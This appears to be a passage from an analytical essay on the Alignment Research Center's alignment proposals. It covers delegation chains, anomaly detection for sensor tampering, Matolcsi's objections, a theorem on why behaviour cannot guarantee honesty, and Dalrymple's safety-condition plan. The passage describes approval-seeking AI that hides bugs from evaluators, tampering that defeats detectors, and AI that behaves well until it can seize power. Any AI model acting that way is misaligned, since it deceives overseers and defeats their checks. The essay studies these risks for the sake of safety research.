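If people are frank, the AI buys the power stations whichever future it consults. But if they are loyal, it can learn from their scores only which future they live in. People in the party future no longer tell it that it should have saved its money, so their wishes give it no reason to save. Under this scheme, gathering resources is worthwhile only because an AI that fails to gather them later disappoints people, and their disappointment counts against the choice that led to it.

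Christiano didn't think anyone could restore this incentive without giving up decoupled evaluation. The natural repair is to have the AI ignore what people think of other futures and measure how satisfied they are with their own, perhaps by the share of their requests that it fulfils. This would again favour the power stations, because an AI with more resources can fulfil more requests. But the AI could also raise the score by persuading people to request less, which is the kind of manipulation that decoupling was supposed to prevent.

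Another solution would be to keep people ignorant, but that fits poorly with the rest of the plan, which depends on people getting honest answers to narrow questions such as "Does our AI control less energy than its rivals?" Someone who can ask that at any time won't stay ignorant for long. Honest answers may help an earlier delegate avoid a bad path, but people further down that path also learn from them what they stand to lose.

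It might help to separate lying from attachment. If the mother privately thinks the parties were a mistake, an AI that predicts people well could perhaps tell that her public answer is false. But she may sincerely prefer the future that contains her daughter, and then somebody has to decide how much her preference should count. A rule that ignored every preference for one's own future would be short, so by the working test it would add little to the information about values that the plan needs. It would also ignore anyone with good reasons to think their own future was better.

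Christiano separated this difficulty from the more general one that people might regret something about their own early deliberation, such as years spent in a sect that shaped how they think. He considered regret a problem for basically any approach, because any plan that trusts people's later reflection needs some way to handle reflection they come to reject. Hiding the AI's early failures seemed to him more distinctive of the delegation chain.

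He also thought such problems were even worse for many other approaches to defining values. In any scheme with decoupled evaluation, the people who supervise an AI might rate their own world far above the alternatives. He thought proposals that don't use indirect normativity avoid the problem only because they are vague about what "values" means. This comparison fairly defends ARC's decision to study the chain, but it doesn't restore the AI's reason to gather resources.

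Judging a future from outside is awkward even without any loyalty. Christiano and colleagues list a serious complication, which is that the person judging a future may have different preferences from everyone in it. For example, people who grew up among power stations might be thrifty and see little value in thirty years of parties. Christiano and colleagues still thought the basic idea could probably work. But their plan against manipulation also needs answers about what could have happened, a problem they left open. Together, these problems make their version of the chain look unfinished in several places.

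### Small errors that add up

Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that small errors at each step of reflection could make the whole process go badly wrong, a risk for any long process of this kind.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the errors. Suppose that every day there is a probability *p* that a delegate makes a mistake from which the chain never recovers, and that the risk on one day doesn't depend on any other. The probability that the chain is still intact after *n* days is:

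(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Daily chance of an unrecoverable error | Intact after 1 year | Intact after 10 years | Intact after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69% | 2.6% | practically none |
| 0.001% | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |

Both rates are invented, since nobody has measured these probabilities. But almost every chain fails within ten years even if the person is right 99.9% of the time. One fatal error in 100,000 days may still be too many for a chain that has to last a century.

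The result changes a lot if chains can recover. Suppose the daily chance of going wrong is again 0.1%, but a chain that has gone wrong has a 1% chance each day of correcting itself. After the first year or two, about 91% of chains would be on course, and this would remain true as long as the two rates held. Recovery therefore matters at least as much as care. If a delegate picks a tired successor, there will probably be a rested one by the end of the week. But a successor with a mild contempt for outsiders may think the contempt is justified and choose someone who shares it, and later successors may do the same.

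How delegates choose can also raise the error rate. Suppose there are a million candidates in the worlds the AI is considering, and ten of them are dangerous but seem more trustworthy than the rest. A delegate who picks whoever seems most trustworthy will choose one of those ten every time.

Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in a footnote, where they call it "adverse selection". They suggest that a delegate who suspects it might prefer to trust a probability distribution over people instead of one person. In the example, a delegate could choose at random from the 10,000 candidates who seem most trustworthy, which reduces the chance of a dangerous choice from certainty to 0.1%. But if a chain faced that 0.1% risk every day and nobody could recover from a dangerous choice, only 2.6% of chains would be intact after ten years.

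### The comparison with life before AI

ARC's main answer is that people already run this risk. Christiano and colleagues compare ordinary life to a "bucket brigade", a line of people passing buckets of water to put out a fire. Every day, people make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they hope the person at the far end will reach good conclusions. With the delegation chain, an AI also finds out what kind of tomorrow they want and helps bring it about. People can still change slowly and cautiously, as they do now. The researchers say it is "not at all clear" that the process leads somewhere good, but they think the question is basically the same as it would be without AI.

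The comparison is somewhat reassuring about the error rate. Over ten years, most people don't join cults or lose their reason, so the daily chance of an obvious and permanent failure must be far below 0.1% in ordinary life. It is weaker evidence about errors that nobody would notice. An AI might also make some mistakes rarer, for instance by telling a woman that the charity she is about to join is a front.

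But the chain differs from ordinary life in three ways. People don't choose tomorrow's self from a million candidates, so ordinary life involves much less adverse selection. Real people also live through each day and can be surprised by it, whereas much of the chain exists only as an AI's predictions of what people would say. If those predictions are slightly biased, the bias may carry over from one delegate to the next. Finally, a person who develops foolish values usually has limited power to act on them, but in ARC's plan a very capable AI acts on the result of the chain.

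The reply is a reasonable first answer to the criticism that the chain creates a new danger, although the differences above weaken it. When critics instead object that nobody has specified which deliberation deserves trust, the reply changes the standard, so that the aim no longer has to give people what they want, only to turn out no worse than their own unaided efforts.

A chain of delegation can pass ARC's comparison without specifying human values. Suppose that without AI, people had a 30% chance of eventually reaching good values. A chain that preserved those odds would pass, but it would still fail to specify human values seven times out of ten. This also affects the working test. The chain seems to need so little information about values partly because ARC doesn't require it to end in the right place.

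The lower standard is defensible. If no available method does better than ordinary human reflection, we can hardly blame an AI plan for relying on it, and a plan that keeps people alive while they reflect is still very valuable. But giving an AI control over most of the world's resources is hard to reverse. People deciding whether to do so need to know how likely a good result is, and they can't learn that from a comparison with the past.

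Christiano and colleagues also address the worry that later people may never work out what to do. They argue that if those people can't solve the problem, there isn't really any hope of a solution, because they can build all kinds of tools, including any type of AI that researchers might have considered building in 2021, and have many generations in which to change. This is persuasive if later people think at least as clearly as people today, but it doesn't apply to a chain that has already gone wrong, because the people at the end would then have worse judgement, despite their better tools. Christiano conceded to Uesato that he had little confidence in humanity's ability to become people worth deferring to, which makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

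### How much ARC promised

Whether these doubts are fatal also depends on the chain's purpose. Christiano later gave a much plainer account in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*. He said ARC hoped to train AI systems by asking how much people like the actions the systems propose. If people knew everything the AI knew, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings train a model. ELK would supply the facts people lack.

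The account has no chain of imaginary delegates, so it avoids the worry that people in a possible future might hide their AI's mistakes. But it leaves open the question that led ARC to the chain. When an AI proposes to buy power stations, people can learn that the stations are real and that no one will get hurt, but they still have to decide whether the purchase is good for the next century. They could approve it on the general grounds that it keeps them safe and leaves them with more options. That is roughly the policy the chain was supposed to justify, but it would rest on people's ordinary judgement instead of the formal definition.

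Someone in the same thread asked about people whose wishes are bad by their own standards or dangerous to others, writing that some people truly want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to change that. The respondent answered that AI should give people time, space and safety to figure out what they want, while keeping options open. A solution like ARC's was no substitute for people deciding how to reflect and what to value. People should also decide when and how AI takes part in that process, without competition forcing them into it. To the respondent, proposals to have AI replace ordinary moral deliberation had all seemed "really bad".

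This aim is modest and sensible, but it doesn't deal with someone who wants to hurt others. He too would get time, space and safety, along with an AI that gathers resources for him. Somebody would have to limit what he could do with them, and people disagree about what the limits should be. Honest answers would reveal a planned attack, but they would be less useful if he were lawfully buying up the only water supply in a valley.

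Narrow elicitation could also have an even more modest role, as a stopgap. In the most ambitious version of ELK, people would extract a model's whole understanding of what humans want, turn it into a utility function and give that to an AI, which requires eliciting something as complicated and vague as human values. Questions about cameras, or about tiny machines in people's brains, are much more manageable, and the answers might keep people safe until researchers solve alignment in some other way.

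Small errors are less of a threat to a stopgap. At a daily risk of 0.1%, 69% of chains are still intact after one year, but almost none are after ten. However, a stopgap leaves value specification unsolved, and somebody still has to solve it before the stopgap ends.

ARC's report claims more than this. Christiano and colleagues thought that narrow answers might be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very general and powerful AI. But they also expected that people would later be able to build quite different kinds of AI, so they don't seem to have intended the chain as the final definition of what an AI should aim at. People can recover from many of the errors in this version if they can still replace the goal once they find a better one, but replacing it will come too late if the AI has already used its influence in ways that nobody can reverse.

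## 2022 to 2026: attempts to define "normal" and "safe" precisely

If people may be unable to replace a bad goal later, they need to know in advance that the goal they choose picks out the right futures. In 2021, ARC mostly relied on readers' sense of what "normal" and "safe" mean. If these concepts are clear in familiar conditions, someone should be able to say how to check whether a situation is normal or safe. ARC has since tried to define "normal" by example, while the alignment researcher David Dalrymple has proposed spelling out conditions that would rule out catastrophe.

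### Learning what is normal from trusted cases

Christiano described ARC's approach, which he developed with Mark Xu, in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It turns the informal idea of a normal causal history into a procedure:

1. Collect many cases in which the predicted footage shows the diamond staying in the vault, and in which people are sure that it really stays.
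2. Find an explanation of why the predictor produces that footage in these cases.
3. When a new plan also leads to good-looking footage, check whether the same explanation covers it. If it doesn't, flag the plan as an anomaly.

ARC wants a mechanistic explanation of the footage that refers only to the inputs and the predictor's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Saying that the predictor learned to match reality, where diamonds tend to stay put, is not enough. The explanation must cover why millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, why several cameras show it from consistent angles, and why it looks like the same stone from one frame to the next. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light in the simulation keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

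Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies, since the image is now stable only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation would fail even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but the theft was a large disturbance that the robber engineered to leave the same arrangement behind. Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason. If someone could, he thinks we could plausibly define what they did as not stealing it.

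This procedure uses examples that people supply and a formal notion of explanation, so nobody has to define "diamond" or "steal". Christiano thinks the cases that matter, in which people appear to be safe, are similar, but he doesn't work through one.

The procedure also differs from ordinary anomaly detection in that it looks for unusual computations rather than unusual inputs. The predictor may handle an unusual input, such as a vault under purple light, in its usual way, and an ordinary-looking scene may set off an unusual computation.

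ARC still had to define what counts as an explanation. Proving that a large network will behave in a certain way seems hopeless, so ARC wanted something weaker, which it calls a heuristic argument. Mathematicians use such arguments when they treat prime numbers as if they were scattered at random and conclude that there are probably infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. The conclusion is convincing without a proof, although further information could overturn it. In 2022, ARC had no adequate formal account of these arguments and was devoting about a third of its research effort to finding one.

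### Bad reasons in the trusted cases

A real predictor might have thousands of reasons for forecasting that the diamond will look safe, and a few of them could be bad. ARC's answer requires people to estimate how common the bad reasons are, but not to identify them.

In the simplest version, the reasons don't overlap, and reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the trusted cases. People choose a small number ε that they are confident exceeds the total share of bad reasons. A set of reasons *G* then counts as "plausibly good" if

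sum of *p*ₖ over the reasons in *G* ≥ (1 − ε) × sum of *p*ₖ over all reasons

To check a new plan, the procedure searches for the plausibly good set that explains the footage worst. If that set fails to explain the footage, the plan is suspect.

Some invented figures show how this works.

| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| The locks stop a thief | 4.5% |
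| An alarm scares a thief away | 0.49% |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.01% |

If ε is 0.1%, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering but none of the other reasons, so the procedure flags only tampering. If ε is 1%, a set can leave out both tampering and the alarm, so the procedure also flags plans that rely on the alarm. So ε has to be larger than the combined share of all bad reasons and smaller than the share of any good reason people want to keep. Christiano gives an extreme case in which a billion equally common mechanisms make objects stay put and ε is one in a billion. The procedure then can't distinguish any one of those mechanisms from tampering. He considers such false positives mild and manageable.

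### Clever defences look suspicious too

He was more worried about plans that work for a good reason that never came up in the trusted cases. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of those cases, and the AI later stops a robber with a new defence. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the procedure may flag the defence as readily as it would flag a hacked camera. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's forum copy of the post, argued that this is the typical important case. That seems right for ARC's plan, because people would want a very capable AI mainly for things nobody has done before.

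Christiano suggested using more than one sensor, for example a pressure plate under the diamond as well as a camera in front of it. In the trusted cases, the two readings agree because the diamond causes both. This is still true after a clever defence, but not after tampering, when the robber has fooled the camera in one way and the plate in another.

The revised procedure looks for an explanation that accounts for the sensors' agreement in the trusted cases and for each reading separately in the new case. It then checks whether any such explanation leaves the agreement in the new case unexplained. After a clever defence, an explanation of the two readings has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond in place, and the diamond's presence explains why the readings agree. After tampering, the explanation can be that the robber fooled the camera and fooled the plate, which doesn't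 explain why the two false readings match. The procedure therefore flags the tampering and accepts the defence. In 2022, ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

### Where value judgements come back

Choosing trusted cases for a diamond takes almost no knowledge of human values, because somebody can lock a stone in a vault overnight and check it in the morning. Choosing examples of safe people is harder. They could include a boxer, a monk who fasts for a week, or a woman who never goes out because her husband prefers it. The procedure may flag boxing if the designers leave out the boxer, and it may accept the woman's confinement as normal if they include her.

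By the working test introduced earlier, the examples still require little information. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so verdicts on 100,000 cases carry at most 100,000 bits, about as much as a few pages of text. The choice of cases adds some information, but the total is presumably far less than a complete ranking of outcomes would take. This supports ARC's view that defining "safe" takes only a modest amount of information about values, as Armstrong's argument about partial preferences would also suggest.

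But the examples don't show which novelties are harmless. When a patient first lives with a pig's kidney, or an implant first keeps a person's thoughts steady, the cause is one that no earlier case contains. The procedure can detect that both causes are new, but it can't determine which one people should welcome. If people decide case by case, each decision adds to the count, and a powerful AI could produce novelties much faster than people can consider them.

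Using several sensors would reduce the number of decisions, but the choice of sensors would then matter more. Suppose the designers measure a factory worker's well-being by her blood tests and how far she can walk. A new drug makes her healthier, but also makes her do whatever her manager says. Both readings improve because she is healthier, so the procedure accepts the drug. The procedure doesn't account for her obedience because nobody chose a sensor for independence. It finds the common cause of whatever people decided to measure, and deciding what to measure requires some idea of what safety should protect.

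### Tests on existing models

EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, tested several simpler versions of the idea that don't require ARC's theory and reported the results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*. The techniques worked very well on many tasks but not all. Methods that analysed a model's mechanisms did not consistently beat simpler ones that used only its activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Detection worked better when the researchers judged a whole batch of cases together, which is less helpful if a single bad plan could be disastrous.

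*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes tests of anomaly detection methods on "quirky" datasets, which the researchers altered so that they knew where the anomalies were. It concludes that the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones. None of this tests ARC's formal proposal, which nobody has been able to build.

There may also be cases where no efficient method works. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. To test whether a number *n* is prime, choose a random smaller number *a* and check whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, always pass. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and repeating the test will never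 reveal which. Mathematicians have other tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The worry is that a predictor might contain two such mechanisms, one for a real diamond and one for a fake, with no efficient test to tell them apart.

### Matolcsi's doubts

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. He explained why in three posts, which ARC recommended to readers who want to understand objections to its plans.

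Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. He finds it hard to believe that any rule could class this as the usual reason the diamond is safe and still class a hacked camera as unusual. He thinks that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the alarm, whereas his colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish situations. He admits that this disagreement may not be meaningful, since nobody has anything close to a working algorithm.

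ARC also suggested that people could tell tampering from honest defence because half-finished tampering is usually visible. If an AI plans to hack two cameras and we delete one of the hacks from its plan, one camera will show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If the AI plans to lock the door and we delete that step, a thief may take the diamond, but both cameras will show that it has gone. People could therefore delete parts of a plan and look for predictions that contradict each other, which would require no judgement about values.

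Matolcsi likes the idea but lists several problems. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets, though he expects an efficient search could deal with this. An AI that hires people to do the tampering avoids the contradiction, because the people hired either do the whole job or don't start. If the robber is also attacking the cameras, an honest AI has to defend all of them. Deleting half its defences would leave some cameras showing the truth and others showing the robber's forgery, so the check would flag an AI that had done nothing wrong. ARC had no solution to this last problem.

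Matolcsi also discusses a simpler problem, safe distillation, which more clearly separates defining "normal" from detecting departures from it. In this problem, people have a slow model that they trust and a fast one that they don't. Anomalies are defined exactly, as cases in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The task is to detect them without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic about this too. Suppose the slow model plays chess by searching every possible continuation and the fast one is a neural network. The two may often choose the same moves, but he can't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search. If he is right, even a perfect definition of "normal" would leave much of the problem unsolved.

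He also doubts that the approach would catch an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power. Such an AI behaves well to gain power later and eventually attacks people for the same reason, so the attack isn't unusual if the AI's behavior is described broadly enough.

An ARC researcher replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most. He put more weight on the intermediate goal of explaining neural networks at all, which he expected to be useful for something. In a fuller answer in 2026, after returning to ARC, Christiano said its plans had become bolder and easier to prove wrong. ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take only facts about the outside world as given. It therefore no longer needs a rule for deciding which parts of a model deserve an explanation, which Matolcsi had considered a central obstacle. Christiano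 agreed with Matolcsi that explaining an AI guarantees nothing about another AI it builds.

These replies mostly concern how to find explanations. They don't provide a way to tell a harmless novelty from a harmful one once people have an explanation, which is what matters most for defining "safe".

### ARC's position in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, according to *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganised its research around the narrower question of how to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and counting the outcomes. If a network does something catastrophic once in a billion runs, a million runs have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. ARC hopes to estimate such probabilities from the network's weights instead, and then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

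This needs a definition of catastrophe, or at least a way of scoring what a model does. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post giving one ARC researcher's personal view, lists "something to align to" among the ingredients of the plan and says ARC has recently spent very little time on it. The version the researcher finds most plausible is close to the 2021 plan and also relies on users' future selves and decoupled evaluation. The researcher calls this ingredient the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and doesn't expect to be able to test methods for it for years.

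Anomaly detection is now an optional ingredient. The same post says that it would prevent both deceptive behaviour and cheating on training tasks if it worked, but that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture. The author can't explain how it would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but work on it is mostly set aside for now.

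Christiano is a little more hopeful. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return as executive director, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes, according to a footnote, that explanations will help people define a training goal by the causes of what they observe, rather than by the observations themselves. ARC hasn't developed this idea much lately because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be harder. A reply in the comments, apparently his, calls defining goals this way the main philosophically tangled part of the project. The idea is to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain patterns in the observations, and he describes his reasons for thinking it will work as "far from a complete story".

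ARC still presents honest answers about hidden facts, combined with people's later judgement, as a possible route to a safe goal, but it is no longer working on that route directly. It has not withdrawn the 2021 argument or filled in the missing parts.

The comments also contain a possible substitute for a definition of "safe". People could ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. Nobody would have to define harm in advance, because investigators would only need to recognise it. But an AI might do harm that no investigation would reveal. People could instead ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. The person who suggests this in a reply thinks a good answer would solve most of the problem, but accepts that it isn't bulletproof. Because this test relies on hindsight, it would also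 miss any influence that left the investigators content.

Another commenter argues that the difficulty comes earlier. To use an explanation of a network, people have to decide which differences inside it matter, perhaps by asking whether a change would make its behaviour unacceptable. The commenter says the entire problem then becomes defining words like "acceptable", because someone has to say acceptable to whom, over what period and with what effects on other people. Facts about the network's weights could not answer those questions. Similarly, whether an employee did what a manager wanted may depend on the purpose of the request and on whether the manager had made a mistake.

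This is a strong objection to the idea that explaining a network would be enough to align it with people's intentions. It applies less to ARC's plan for safety, which never relied on finding the meaning of "acceptable" in the weights. The commenter also accepts that explanations could give strong assurance about limited matters, such as whether a system hid information or did something irreversible without asking. Narrow elicitation deals with matters of this sort, but how much a list of them can cover is still an open question.

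### Why behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty

ARC wants to look inside models because a model's answers can't show whether it is honest. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, mentioned earlier, makes this claim precise.

They describe the training environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reported measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers don't observe it. The graph therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the AI's training score, and the developers can reward only answers that match their best guess. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one under the AI's model of the world. If the AI is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are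 also the truthful ones.

Another example concerns an AI that says whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples and gets every label right. Elsewhere, there is code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Let *D* be the AI's answer, *Y* the truth and *E* the engineer's verdict, and compare two goals:

truth score = 1 if *D* = *Y*, and 0 otherwise

approval score = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise

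An AI that seeks only approval is the counterpart of the human simulator in the SmartVault. It does perfectly in training, where *E* always equals *Y*, but when it finds a bug the engineer would miss, it says the code is fine. The core of the proof is that if a training strategy doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the approval-seeking one, however good the feedback.

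A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that scores as well as possible will reproduce them, so no such agent is honest. Random mistakes do less damage because the AI can't learn to copy them.

Much of the main result follows directly from its premise. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either the honest or the dishonest agent, and they conclude that the developers can't be certain which they will get. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest agent is, and in practice training might strongly favour honesty for reasons nobody has proved. Even so, the result shows that more or better labels can't guarantee an honest agent as long as the evaluator would be wrong in some situations.

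The theorem covers only indifferent strategies, so it doesn't apply to a strategy that chooses between two equally successful agents based on how they compute their answers. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback based on a model's internals as future work. ARC's search for explanations would supply such feedback if it succeeded.

They also assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This sets aside the dispute about frozen brains and value-laden concepts, so the theorem shows that honesty is hard to guarantee even when nobody disagrees about what the words mean.

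### If honest answers remain out of reach

If nobody finds a reliable way to get honest answers to narrow questions, people won't be able to tell a safe tomorrow from a convincing picture of one, and the delegation chain will fail at its first step. This would be true even if ARC is right that people need few value judgements to recognise a safe tomorrow.

This would not prove right the critics who call ARC's concepts value-laden, because a complete theory of human values would not help anyone find the bug in the code example. Specifying values directly would run into the same problem. An AI with a perfect list of what is good would still need honest information, or honest internal estimates, about which outcomes have the features on that list.

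Even a detector that misses only a few plans involving tampering gives little protection if those plans tend to score best. The same problem arises with plans that fool human judges. People could limit the search to plans they understand, but they would lose some of the benefit of a powerful AI.

Another response is not to build systems whose knowledge people have to extract. Dalrymple takes this route.

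### Stating the conditions for safety

Dalrymple set out his plan in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People and AI systems would together build an explicit model of the world, which humans would understand as they understand existing science. An AI would then look for plans that meet stated conditions within that model. Dalrymple considers building such a model much more plausible than eliciting latent knowledge from an AI trained as a single unit.

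The "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is his bet about the conditions. "Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions, as opposed to goals. The hypothesis is that humans can understand some set of features of possible futures for which the following holds. Write τ for the course of events over a limited period and *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ for the features:

if *f*₁(τ), …, *f*ₘ(τ) are all near 0, then existential safety is very likely

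Existential safety means that no catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Meeting the conditions implies existential safety, but a future may violate them and still be fine, so they don't need to mark the exact boundary of "safe". ARC gets the same advantage by staying well away from unclear cases. The conditions must also be ones that some plan can satisfy, or they are useless.

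If the hypothesis is true, people can exclude catastrophe without specifying most of what they value. Dalrymple's favoured candidates for the conditions concern boundaries. One way to define a boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. If you know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells you nothing further about the inside:

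*P*(inside | blanket, outside) = *P*(inside | blanket)

For a person, the blanket would include the skin and the senses. An AI would have to respect such boundaries at many levels, from cells and people up to larger groups. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple's view that this needs little ethics or aesthetics. Respecting boundaries might prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, where something crosses a person's boundary from outside. It probably would not prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary, and an AI that tried to cure cancer might violate the boundary.

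The plan has a limited aim, which *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation from April 2023, describes as ethically ending the period of acute risk without creating catastrophic risks worse than the present ones. People would still have to decide what to do afterwards, including about cancer. The plan therefore postpones most of value specification, as ARC's does, but it replaces the daily judgements of a chain of delegates with written conditions.

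Dalrymple acknowledges that writing those conditions involves value judgements. Writing as davidad, he explains that a superintelligent system would be allowed to argue only that its proposed plan satisfies the formal specification. Such an argument contains nothing about what is good, so the system would have no opportunity to talk people into bad values. People would argue about values before or while drafting the specification, with help only from AI systems no smarter than humans. He accepts that someone could still misuse the design by removing one of its safeguards.

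This arrangement protects the drafters from a very persuasive AI, while ARC's delegates can't be sure of that protection. But the drafters have to get the conditions right in advance, whereas a delegate can correct an earlier judgement. One critic who responded to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of rules would ensure existential safety. Yudkowsky's burning building example partly supports this doubt, because a search strong enough to find every gap in the rules will find the harms that nobody listed. Boundaries are a better starting point than a list of clauses, since one condition about the skin rules out bullets, poisons and viruses without naming them.

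They also need exceptions. A vaccination crosses the skin, and every conversation crosses the senses. A rule against all crossings would forbid both, while a rule against harmful ones would need a definition of harm. An exception for crossings the person agreed to works for vaccination but less well for conversation, because an AI that chooses its words skilfully can get people to agree to almost anything. A rule could allow ordinary conversation between humans and tightly restrict what AI systems may say. That would take only a little information about values, but it would give up much of the help people hope to get from AI.

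Dalrymple later became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of ambitious research, where he works on safe transformative AI. The hypothesis is still unconfirmed. Confirming it would require a list of conditions and good reason to believe that no plan could satisfy them all and still end in catastrophe.
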